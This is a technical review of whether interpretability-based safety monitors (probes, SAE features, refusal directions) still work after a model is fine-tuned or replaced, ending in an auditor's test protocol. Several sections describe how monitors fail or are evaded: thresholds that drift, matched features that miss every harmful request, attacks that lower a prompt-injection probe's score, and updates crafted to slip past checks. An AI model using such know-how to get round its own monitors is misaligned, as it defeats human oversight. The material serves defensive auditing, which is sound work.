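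A cheaper test measures how far the two features' contributions differ at the layer where the SAE reads the model, before later layers process them. Li shows that this layer error equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine of the features' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions and strengths are identical (c = r = 1), the error is 2 − 2ρ, so the pair stays within 0.25 only if ρ is at least 0.875. Using this cutoff, Li wrongly predicted the result of the output test for just 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. One of the errors recurred on new images: the pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451. Two features can therefore add nearly the same thing to a layer and still affect the output differently.

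### What chance alone produces

Li also measured how often unrelated features pass the test. When the second SAE had random decoder directions, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed. Even a 12 percent pass rate is therefore clear evidence of a real correspondence.

Results from other tests of SAEs look much weaker when compared with a chance baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared normally trained SAEs on language models with SAEs that had some weights fixed at random values or decoder directions kept close to random ones during training. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for how well their features matched written descriptions, against 0.90 for the normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting known concepts from a few features, and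 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behavior.

A good description is thus weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model uses, and two similar descriptions are weak evidence of a shared feature. When a judge rates 8 percent of matched features as similar, we need to compare that with its rate for randomly paired features. The editing score shows that causal tests need a baseline too. That benchmark measures whether an SAE's features can be used to make precise edits, which apparently doesn't require the features to have been learned. Li's test is harder to pass by accident because it requires two particular features to have the same effect.

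Matching can also create agreement by itself. Yang measured how selectively each feature activated for one part of speech, such as nouns, and tested whether features that were selective early in training were also selective at the end. At step 46, before the features had stabilized, the correlation was 0.03 when Yang matched features by index. It rose to about 0.30 when an algorithm paired features with similar activations. Because selectivity was also computed from the activations, the algorithm had in effect chosen pairs with similar selectivity.

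The signs of the correlations between matched units also need a baseline. Sweeney found that about 50 percent were negative even in shuffled data, because a correlation between unrelated units is as likely to be negative as positive.

Rare features are especially prone to matching by chance. Suppose two features are each active on 2 of 20,000 tokens. If they share one of those tokens, their correlation is about 0.5, which is roughly Stecher's cutoff. Among 30,000 features that are each active on two random tokens, about six would share a token with a given rare feature by chance. Stecher's team avoided such coincidences by excluding rarely active features, but a safety monitor may depend on a rare feature.

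### A correlation of 0.95 that misses every harmful request

Even a correlation far above chance can hide the failure that matters most. In the following example, an old feature serves as a monitor for chemical weapons, and an algorithm has matched it to a feature in a new SAE. Each feature is either active (1) or inactive (0):

| Texts | Number | Old feature | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and lessons about dangerous chemicals | 955 | 1 | 1 |
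| Warning labels on cleaning products | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipes with unfamiliar additives | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| Other ordinary texts | 8,955 | 0 | 0 |
| Requests for help making a chemical weapon | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The correlation between the features is 0.95 on the 10,000 ordinary texts, but the old feature catches all ten harmful requests and the new one catches none. Adding those requests to the data lowers the correlation only to 0.945, so a larger random sample of text would not reveal the problem. A language model asked to describe the features would probably write "dangerous chemicals" for both, because they are active on nearly all the same texts.

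The new SAE might also have no feature for such requests. Korznikov's team tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43 percent. If neither SAE has learned the rare feature, no matching method can find it.

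### Turning a match into evidence

Defenders of matching can accept all this and reply that a match is only a hypothesis. An auditor should test it on inputs that weren't used to find it, then intervene on both features and compare the effects. If the pair passes both tests, there is some reason to trust the match, however it was found.

Li's results support much of this reply. On 500 new photographs, the numbers of passing pairs were 316, 1,045 and 1,783, almost the same as the original 304, 1,057 and 1,790. When Li split the original test images in half, about 98 to 99 percent of the pairs, depending on the setting, had the same result on both halves. Whether a pair passed was therefore stable on images of this kind. Sweeney's results give some support from language models too. Between separately trained models, the few pairs that stayed matched across several kinds of text also had the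 fitted sign when tested by intervention.

The link between a feature's effects and its meaning is weaker. Li tried to name features by the objects they responded to in labeled photographs, but more than 90% got no name. Where both features in a pair had names, the names matched in all 201 pairs that passed the test of effects and in 29 of the 30 that failed. A shared name was therefore almost no help in predicting whether two features had the same effect. A test of effects also doesn't show whether a feature still detects what a monitor needs it to detect.

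Held-out inputs also help only if they include the cases the monitor is meant to catch. In the chemical-weapons example, if both features add the same vector whenever they are active, the layer error is the number of texts on which they disagree divided by the number on which the old feature is active. Over all 10,010 texts, the error is 100/1,010, or about 0.10, which is within Li's limit of 0.25. On the ten harmful requests alone, it is 10/10, or 1, so the match fails.

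## Does a match survive a new architecture or a new training run?

When a model is trained from scratch, its unit numbers don't correspond to those of its predecessor, and nobody knows the correct matching in advance. An auditor can judge a proposed match only by whether it recurs on other texts, predicts new activations and passes causal tests. Results so far are poor for single units and much better for directions in activation space.

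### Two generations of Qwen

Alibaba trained its Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 language models separately, but models of the same size have the same number of residual-stream units. Sweeney matched the 896 units of one 0.5-billion-parameter model to the 896 units of the other by absolute correlation, once each on Wikipedia text, school mathematics problems and short programming tasks. Only 28 units had the same partner and the same sign of correlation all three times. The correlation was negative in ten of those pairs.

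Chance is very unlikely to explain why 28 units got the same partner in all three matchings. If the matchings were random and independent, each unit would have a 1 in 896² chance of this, so the expected number of such units would be about 0.001. But an auditor could not trust the partners of the other 868 units, and a monitored unit is far more likely to be one of those.

Sweeney also fitted maps of the whole residual stream between the 1.5-billion-parameter models. Each map was fitted on 70,656 tokens and then had to predict one model's activations from the other's on as many new tokens:

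| Map | R² on new text |
|---|---|
| Numbering kept | −0.971 |
| Best reordering | −0.742 |
| Best reordering with signs | −0.722 |
| Rotation | 0.146 |
| Ridge regression | 0.467 |

Ridge regression is a linear map fitted with a penalty on large weights. A negative R² means that always predicting the average would have been more accurate. That sounds worse than it is, because a reordering cannot scale down an uncertain prediction. With standardized units, its R² is

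R² = 2r − 1

where r is the average correlation between partners, so any r below 0.5 gives a negative score. The signed reordering's −0.722 corresponds to an r of about 0.14. A rotation cannot shrink its predictions either, and by the same formula its r is about 0.57. Much of what the two models represent is therefore shared, but they spread it over their units differently. Even ridge regression leaves more than half the variance unexplained, and a rare safety feature could be in that half.

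One-to-one matching did better on two 10-million-parameter models that differed only in their random seed. Signed matching lowered the loss barrier between them from 1.68 to 0.42. But the merging experiments showed that a lower barrier does not prove that the individual pairs are right.

### Pushing matched units

Sweeney then tested the ten negative pairs causally. In one model, Sweeney raised a unit by some number of its standard deviations at every token and recorded how the scores for possible next tokens changed. In the other model, Sweeney pushed the partner equally hard, either in the direction given by the fitted sign or in the opposite one. The table shows the average correlation between the two models' changes, on text that played no part in choosing the pairs:

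| Size of the push | Fitted sign | Sign ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | +0.132 | −0.112 |
| 4 standard deviations | +0.154 | −0.083 |
| 8 standard deviations | +0.185 | −0.010 |

All ten pairs did better with the fitted sign at every strength, so the signs are real. At the greatest strength, replacing the partner with a random unit gave +0.022.

The highest correlation is not the best evidence for the match. With a push of 2 standard deviations, the values in the two columns are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as they would be if each unit's effect were proportional to the push. At 8, both values are higher, which suggests that very hard pushes disturb the two models in similar ways whatever their sign. The gap between the columns also shrinks, from 0.244 to 0.195.

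A correlation of 0.185 accounts for only about 3 percent of the variance, so the paired units are far from interchangeable. The correlation is probably not low mainly because the wrong partners were chosen. A rotation that spread the push over all 896 units reached only +0.209, and when Sweeney kept only the largest entry of a rotation, that entry gave the same partner and sign in all ten cases. The later layers of the two models may use the same signal differently. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models, 15 stable pairs averaged +0.140, compared with +0.052 when Sweeney shuffled the partners.

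### Matching layers as well as units

A new architecture may also have a different number of layers, so an auditor has to decide where to look for the counterpart. The method in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* solves both problems together. First, it computes a transport plan between units for every pair of layers, using 1 − correlation as the cost. The total cost of each plan then becomes one entry in a table of costs between layers. Suppose model A has two layers and model B has three:

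| | B layer 1 | B layer 2 | B layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A layer 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A layer 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A second transport problem matches the layers. Each of A's two layers has a mass of 1/2, and each of B's three layers receives 1/3. The optimal plan sends 1/3 from A's first layer to B's first and the remaining 1/6 to B's second. A's second layer sends 1/6 to B's second layer and 1/3 to B's third. To predict a unit in A's first layer, the method follows the unit plans into B's first two layers and averages the results with weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

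Like soft matching between units, this plan must assign all the mass in both models. A's first layer has more mass than any one layer of B can take, so the plan has to split it whether or not B divides that layer's work among several layers. When each layer of a shallow model spreads over several layers of a deeper one, the spread is partly due to this constraint. The order of the matches is more informative because the method doesn't constrain it. In the language models tested, early layers mostly matched early layers and late layers matched late ones.

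The scores below are average correlations between real and predicted activations on held-out sentences. "Best single layer" is the usual method, which pairs each layer with its cheapest match. "Shuffled layers" keeps the unit plans but gives each layer the mixture of layers meant for another:

| Models | Multi-level transport | Shuffled layers | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-3.2 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 |
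| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Llama-3.2 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Llama-3.2 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 |

Multi-level transport scores highest in every row, but the shuffled version comes close and beats the best single layer in four of the six. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging over several layers, which smooths out errors, rather than from finding the right layers. A high score is weak evidence that the transport plan has found the layer a monitor should read.

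The language-model tests also left out rotations, because including them would have taken too much computation. In vision transformers, allowing rotations raised the range of scores from 0.149–0.588 to 0.580–0.850. Leaving them out probably lowers the language-model scores too, since the residual streams of language models can also be rotated once the gains are folded into the weights.

### The best layer can move

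Even within one family of models, the best layer for a probe can change with size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied probes that tell test prompts from real use. Manek built them from 203 contrasting pairs of prompts, scored them on a separate benchmark, and recorded which layer worked best. A depth of 0 is the start of the model and 1 is the end:

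| Model | Depth of the best layer | AUROC there |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.96 | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.97 | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.02 | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.03 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.89 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.98 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.586 |

In both families, the best layer is near the end in some of the smaller models and much earlier in the largest. The two Llama 3.2 models Manek tested show no such shift, with best layers at depths of 0.38 and 0.43. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model peaks very early, at layer 2.

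The early peaks may not be the same feature. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.02 is the first layer. Manek reads the residual stream before each layer acts on it, so at that depth the vector for each token would encode only the token itself. The probe would then be responding to which words the prompt contains, rather than to anything the model had computed from them. An auditor who moved a monitor to the layer with the highest AUROC could end up with one that only detects words.

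The depth at which an intervention works also differs between models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, added each model's own refusal direction at several depths and counted how many harmless prompts the model then refused. In Qwen2.5-72B, the direction had no effect at any strength when added halfway through the model, but could make it refuse every prompt when added three-quarters of the way through. Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 100 percent of prompts when the direction was added at the halfway point, but at most 6 percent when it was added at three-quarters.

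*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) extended the comparison to state-space models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention. A rotation could align the refusal directions of the two architectures, but where one had to read the direction depended on the architecture.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models, so there is no need to match two finished ones. It works like an SAE, except that each feature has separate encoder weights and a separate decoder direction for each model. Both models process the same text. The crosscoder averages the two encoders' outputs for each feature, keeps only the strongest features, and uses them to rebuild both models' activations. Feature 500, for example, has a direction d₅₀₀ᴬ in model A and a direction d₅₀₀ᴮ in model B, even if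 the models differ in width.

A shared feature may not work as an alarm when only the new model is running. If A's encoder gives 4 and B's gives 0, the average is 2, so the feature is active even though only A's encoder responded. Once the developer retires A, the auditor has only B's encoder, which gives 0. An auditor who wants to rely on a shared feature should therefore test it with the new model's activations alone.

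To find features that belong to only one model, researchers compare the lengths of the two decoder directions:

share of A = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

A value near 1 suggests that only A has the feature, and a value near 0.5 suggests that both models have it. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this test wrongly labels many shared features as unique to one model. The cause was the L1 penalty in the original training method, which raises the training loss in proportion to the size of each feature's contribution.

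A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in A and 0.2 in B, and the crosscoder chooses each decoder length d to minimize

(strength − d)² + 0.5d

The best length is the strength minus 0.25, or zero if that would be negative, so the lengths are 1.75 in A and 0 in B. A's share is exactly 1, even though B also has the concept. An auditor monitoring this feature would conclude that the new model had lost it.

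Minder and colleagues developed a check called Latent Scaling, which measures more accurately how much each feature is present in each model. They also trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations and doesn't penalize their size. This greatly reduced the problem.

### Features reserved for one model

Crosscoders also have the opposite bias. A shared feature helps rebuild both models' activations, while a unique feature helps rebuild only one model's, so training favors shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) counter this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* by reserving some features for each model. A feature reserved for model A can neither read model B's activations nor help rebuild them. Their main version reserves 5 percent of its 131,072 features. They trained it with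 BatchTopK on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of two models, after aligning the text because the models split it into different tokens.

The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B and found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a behavior they had not known about in advance. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

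They checked the features in two ways. Strengthening the two political features changed answers to 30 prompts in the expected model but had almost no effect in the other. They also fitted a separate linear map between the models, used it to convert each feature's direction, and asked Claude to judge whether steering with the converted direction had a similar effect in the other model. All the highlighted features received the lowest possible similarity rating.

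Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that Llama may well represent agreement with the Party, but without a direction that corresponds to Qwen's under a linear map. Most of the reserved features revealed no meaningful difference in behavior, and in simulations the new design usually found more of the truly unique concepts but also more false ones. The results also depended on the random seed. All three runs of the main version found the Party feature, but only two found the one for American exceptionalism.

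The method is therefore better at suggesting new things to monitor than at confirming that an old monitor's target is gone. The shared features are more useful for moving a monitor between models. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Llama without using the crosscoder. They translated it to Qwen by combining the shared features most aligned with it, and the translated direction made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

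### Carrying a refusal direction between models

The most thorough test of moving a safety direction comes from Armstrong and colleagues, who used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They sent each model's refusal direction to another model through a ridge regression map fitted on unlabeled prompts and added it to that model's activations while the model answered harmless prompts. The score was

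recovery = (refusals with the carried direction − refusals without) / (refusals with the model's own direction − refusals without)

If a model's own direction raises refusals from 0 to 80 percent and the carried one raises them to 40 percent, recovery is 50 percent. The team also did the reverse, removing the direction while the model answered harmful prompts and measuring how far refusals fell:

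| Direction and map | Recovery when adding | Recovery when removing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction, map fitted on ordinary questions | 54% | 71% |
| The same, with harmful and harmless instructions added to the fit | 102% | 82% |
| Refusal direction, map fitted on mathematics problems only | 2% | 4% |
| Control: random direction sent through the ordinary map | 0% | 2% |
| Control: random direction in the new model | 1% | −1% |

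The controls matter because any strong enough intervention can change what a model does. Armstrong's team cites a 2026 study by Syed in which a direction for misaligned behavior, carried over to a new model, changed that model's behavior, but random directions changed it about as much. In the Armstrong team's own experiment, random directions had almost no effect.

For adding refusals, including 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts in the fit was enough to reach 102 percent. Armstrong and colleagues explain that so few prompts make such a difference because a ridge map shrinks directions toward zero when its training data hardly varies along them. They measure this with a coverage score c, the share of the direction's length that remains after shrinking.

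Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the data's total squared variation is 99 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the ridge penalty is 1. The map multiplies the first entry by 99/(99 + 1) = 0.99 and the second by 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, which gives (0.594, 0.4). The original length was 1 and the new length is 0.72, so c is 0.72.

If the two models correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, the expected angle θ between the carried direction and the new model's own obeys

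sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. In the experiments, runs with c of at least 0.95 recovered 99 percent of the refusal effect on average, and runs with c below 0.8 recovered 4 percent. An auditor can compute c before using the direction, from the old model's activations alone. But with the same kind of map, c did not show which pairs of models would transfer well, because it leaves out κ.

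This is good evidence that separately trained models have corresponding refusal directions. It is less useful for saving work, because the team could build a refusal direction directly in the new model from the same 32 prompts, and that direction recovered 97 percent. The score counts refusals by looking for typical phrases, so it does not show that the two directions respond to the same requests.

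Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, transferred a safety direction from language models to image generators, using maps between the models fitted only on harmless text. With Llama as the source and a ridge map, the share of unsafe images from the generator Flux1-Schnell fell from 30.7 to 11.0 percent. The generator's own direction lowered it to 8.5 percent, and a random direction lowered it only to 28.1 percent. On another generator, Z-Image-Turbo, a random direction cut unsafe images from 30.4 to 17.1 percent but made the images worse, so without this control some of the effect of damaging the images would have been mistaken for improved safety.

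### From a counterpart to an alarm

A direction that steers the new model well may still be poor for detection. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two uses within single models and found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was never the best one for steering. The two can differ because a good probe gives less weight to noisier entries, while the usual steering vector is just the average difference between the classes. Suppose two classes of text differ on average by 1 in each of two independent entries, but the second entry has four times as much variance within each class. The probe's weights are then proportional to (1, 0.25), while the steering vector is (1, 1), about 31 degrees away. An auditor who tests the steering vector by steering but uses the probe for detection hasn't tested the direction used for detection.

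An alarm also needs a threshold, which does not transfer with the direction. Armstrong's team rescales each transferred direction, so its scores have no fixed relation to the original ones. Thresholds also transfer poorly between sets of prompts, so Alpman and Altun recommend setting a new one on harmless traffic similar to what will be monitored. The auditor can use this traffic to set the false-alarm rate, but needs harmful examples to learn how many the alarm misses.

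Attackers may also try to evade a carried probe. Alpman and Altun tested this with a probe for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input), giving an attacker 20 attempts per prompt to add text that would lower the probe's score. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.95, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent it caught only 50 percent of the attacks, compared with 83 percent for a probe trained on the new model. On documents of about 4,000 tokens, carried probes scored 0.72 to 0.76, below the 0.84 of a simple classifier based on word counts.

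Given these results, a carried probe is a stopgap for developers who no longer have the old labeled examples. Alpman and Altun estimate that a carried probe performs about as well as a new probe trained on 4 labeled prompts for XSTest, and on 57 for predicting which mathematics problems are hard. Developers who still have the examples can usually do better by training a new probe.

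## Tests that would settle the question for one monitored feature

In a hypothetical audit, a developer uses a linear probe to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe reads one layer of model A, whose residual stream has 2,048 entries, and its threshold is set to flag 1 percent of harmless requests. The developer fine-tunes A into model A2, and later replaces A2 with model B, whose residual stream has 3,072 entries. After each change, an outside auditor has to decide whether a flag still means that someone asked for help with a cyberattack. The auditor starts with the tests that could make later ones unnecessary.

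### Establishing descent

If A2's weights come from A's, the old unit numbers are a good default and the auditor can skip matching for now. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses unit matching to test statistically for descent. The test pairs the hidden neurons of two models by linear assignment and measures how closely the pairing follows the original numbering. If the models started from separate random weights, every pairing is equally likely under standard training methods. The amount of agreement therefore gives a p-value, the probability of seeing at least that much agreement by chance.

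The test found all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter design, even though one of the descendants had trained on a further 750 billion tokens. Comparing outputs would not have worked as well, because Code Llama descends from Llama 2 but its next-word predictions differ more from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models do.

Renumbering the neurons after fine-tuning would defeat this test, so Zhu and colleagues built a second one. In many current language models, each hidden neuron multiplies two numbers that come from separate weight matrices, and a renumbering has to move both together. The second test matches the two models' neurons by each number separately and checks whether the two pairings agree. It also works across different widths, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. The auditor should run it on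 B too, because a model with a different width can still be built from another model's weights.

If the tests show that A2 descends from A and B does not, then A's numbering does not apply to B. A2 may still have lost the feature, however. B may also be linked to A in other ways, because Zhu and colleagues count a model as independent if it started from its own random weights, even if it learned from another model's outputs.

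### Running the old probe unchanged

The auditor next runs the old probe on A2 with labeled prompts. Here are some invented scores, with an alarm threshold of 1.5:

| Request | Score in A | Score in A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Harmful 2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Harmful 3 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Harmless 1 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Harmless 2 | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| Harmless 3 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

Every score is 2 lower in A2 than in A. The AUROC is 1 in both models, because every harmful request still scores higher than every harmless one. But the probe flags all three harmful requests in A and none in A2. If the scores had risen by 2 instead, the AUROC would still be 1, and the probe would flag two of the three harmless requests.

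Real model updates can also make a fixed threshold fail while barely changing the AUROC. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts and kept them fixed while the model changed. When Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8 to 36.5 percent, while the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Going from Mistral's base model to its chat version raised the false-alarm rate from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while the AUROC fell by less than 0.006.

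The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. Duan's criteria for a stale probe, which rely on AUROC, flagged none of the 18. High similarity between whole layers did not rule out a large change either. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the false-alarm rate roughly tripled.

A monitor with a high AUROC can miss many bad cases even when nothing has changed. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a 2026 test of monitors for language-model agents. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64 percent of the bad cases at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5 percent.

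If the old probe no longer ranks harmful requests above harmless ones in A2, the claim that it still works is false. If the ranking holds and only the threshold is off, the auditor can fix the threshold without matching units or features.

### Checking the bookkeeping

The old probe has 2,048 weights, so it can't run directly on B's activation vectors, which have 3,072 entries. If the developer has also lost the labeled training prompts, the auditor can still use unlabeled text to fit a linear map from B's activations to A's, then apply the old probe to the mapped activations.

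A renumbering audit can find bugs in software that moves probes between models. Sweeney applies a known signed permutation to a copy of one model and checks that the outputs stay the same, that the indices of the important residual-stream entries change, and that the recorded map restores the original indices.

One case used the refusal direction of Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, which Sweeney estimated from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Removing such a direction cut refusals from 20 of 20 harmful prompts to 3. After the renumbering, the model's outputs differed from the original's by at most about 0.00003, and mapping back recovered all ten of the direction's largest entries. In the other case, the attribution check on four language models described earlier, the lists of the ten most important entries also matched after mapping back.

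If the outputs change, the software has probably missed some weights. When Sweeney added biases to a small model and left them out of the renumbering, the model's outputs changed by 10.1. If the test doesn't recover the entry numbers, the software may have applied the map in the wrong direction. The lists rank entries by size and ignore sign, so a map with the right order but the wrong signs would still recover all ten. The auditor should therefore check that the test recovers the probe's scores too.

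Passing this audit validates the software's bookkeeping but does not test the effects of new training. Because the two copies compute the same function, the software could pass perfectly even if fine-tuning had destroyed the feature in A2 or B had never learned it.

### Trying to break the match

The auditor refits the map from B to A after shuffling the texts, pairing A's activations on one text with B's activations on another. If the old probe separates harmful from harmless requests about as well through the shuffled map as through the real one, its success through the real map is not evidence of a match.

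The real match should also stabilize as the auditor adds text. When Sweeney used 39 tokens to match Qwen2.5-1.5B to the mathematics model derived from it, only 5.7 percent of the partners agreed with those from a 36,010-token fit. With 27,044 tokens, 93.6 percent agreed. Such agreement shows only that the estimate is stable, and the match could still be wrong.

### How many harmful examples are enough?

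The most important test uses fresh harmful requests that played no part in fitting the map or setting the threshold. If a monitor misses a share p of such requests, the chance that it catches all of n independent ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and n = 59, this is 0.0485. A monitor that misses 5 percent or more would therefore pass less than 5 percent of the time, so 59 catches out of 59 bound the miss rate below 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. Stricter bounds, or allowing some misses, take more examples:

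| To show a miss rate below | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The auditor has to fix the number in advance, since adding examples until the result looks good invalidates the bound.

The bound holds only for the distribution that the examples came from, so a test on 59 English requests does not bound the miss rate on French ones. It also requires independent examples, and 59 rewordings of ten requests are not independent. Even a varied sample can include too few examples of each kind of attack. If 60 examples cover ten kinds equally, each kind has six, and no misses in six only bounds the miss rate for that kind below 39 percent.

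The test is also hard to pass, since a monitor that misses just 2 percent of harmful examples would catch all 59 only about 30 percent of the time. Shire and Kim's Mistral probe missed a quarter of the harmful prompts even before the update, so for a probe like that, estimating the change in detection rate makes more sense. With 200 harmful examples, a detection rate of 74 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is small enough to detect a fall to 37 percent but not a loss of 3 points.

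Testing each kind of harm separately can catch updates that other checks miss. Shire and Kim built updates designed to lower the probe's scores for one category of harm and leave the rest alone. For one of the three categories they tried, three of five such updates passed both the AUROC check and a check on harmless prompts. A check using 47 to 99 labeled harmful prompts per category flagged all three. But they designed that check after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it against an attacker who expects it.

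### Intervening on the direction

The developer may also argue that B refuses attack requests because it represents them as attacks. To test this, the auditor gives B such requests, removes the direction that the carried probe reads, and counts the refusals. The auditor then repeats the test with random directions at the same layer as a baseline. If removing the probe's direction has about the same effect as removing random ones, the result counts against the developer's causal argument, but not against the alarm. Even if the effect is large, the alarm still has to be tested on fresh harmful requests.

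### Resetting the threshold

The threshold comes last, because changing it cannot fix a probe that ranks requests badly. Shire and Kim reset theirs without new labels by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and setting the threshold so that 1 percent of them scored above it. In all nine comparisons where they report this repair, the false-alarm rate returned to within 2 percent of its target.

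Resetting the probe's threshold doesn't always restore its detection rate. After the update from Mistral's base model to its chat version, the reset probe caught 35.1 percent of harmful prompts in one dataset, down from 39.6 percent before the update. The auditor therefore needs to run the fresh harmful requests again once the threshold is final.

Fitting a map between the models does not remove the need to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim mapped the new model's activations back to the old model and kept the old threshold. The false-alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases when they fitted the map with ridge regression, and in 13 of 27 when they used a rotation.

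The harmless prompts should resemble real traffic, because the best threshold can vary with the data. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), the best threshold for text classifiers ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. The auditor should also control the stored set, because a few harmful prompts hidden in it could raise the threshold enough for the monitor to miss harmful prompts later. The auditor can then check the threshold on a second batch of 1,000 harmless prompts. If the true false-alarm rate is 1 percent, the batch should produce about 10 alarms, and any count from 4 to 16 would be consistent with that rate.

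### Match or retrain?

For a harmful-request monitor, retraining usually takes less compute than matching if someone has kept the labeled prompts. Tsatsos trained each probe on 450 prompts. If each prompt has about 15 tokens, retraining requires running fewer than 7,000 tokens through one model and then fitting a logistic regression. Sweeney's matches between related models needed 36,000 to 99,000 tokens through both models before they settled, although solving the assignment took only a few seconds for 4,096 units. Chaining matches through saved checkpoints takes far more compute. Sweeney's experiment with nine 1,500-step Qwen runs took 115.6 hours on a single GPU.

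Labeling takes the most work, and whether labels can be reused for B depends on what they describe. A request for help with a cyberattack is harmful whichever model receives it, so its label remains valid for B. Labels for a model's own behavior, such as lying or flattering the user, do not carry over this way, because B may lie in response to different prompts. Someone then has to read and label B's replies. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a compromise in which a probe learns first from synthetic examples and then from samples of real use.

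Matching is most useful when there are too few labels to train a new probe, or when the monitor reads an SAE feature that nobody can define well enough to label examples. Sweeney trained a new SAE for the mathematics model in 3,000 steps on about 99,000 tokens. This took little compute, but a new SAE comes with no descriptions of its features, and that one had 6,144. A match can narrow the search to a few candidates for a person to inspect.

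Matching can also help explain a failure. If the old probe fails on A2 but works again through a fitted map, A2 still represents the information, but in a different form. If a newly trained probe also fails despite enough good labels, the layer probably no longer represents the property in a form a linear probe can detect.

### What access the auditor needs

| Test | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Descent | Weights of both models |
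| Old probe, unchanged | The probe, its layer, token position and threshold, and the new model's activations |
| Renumbering audit | Weights of one model, and permission to run a modified copy |
| Match and shuffled baseline | Activations of both models on the same texts |
| Fresh harmful requests | Private labeled prompts, and the monitor's scores on them |
| Intervention | The ability to change activations during a run and see the replies |
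| Threshold | Harmless prompts like real traffic, and the monitor's scores on them |

A developer unwilling to share weights or activations could run the monitor and return only the scores. Those scores would be enough for the tests of the unchanged probe, the fresh harmful requests and the threshold, which together answer most of the auditor's question about the alarm. The auditor would have to trust that the scores came from the deployed model and reveal the private prompts to the developer, who could then train on them. Using new prompts for each audit reduces that risk.

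Matching B to A also requires data from A, and the developer may have deleted A by the time B arrives. A's activations and the texts that produced them would be enough, but the developer has to save them while A still runs. At one layer, activations for 40,000 tokens, with 2,048 four-byte numbers each, take up about 330 megabytes.
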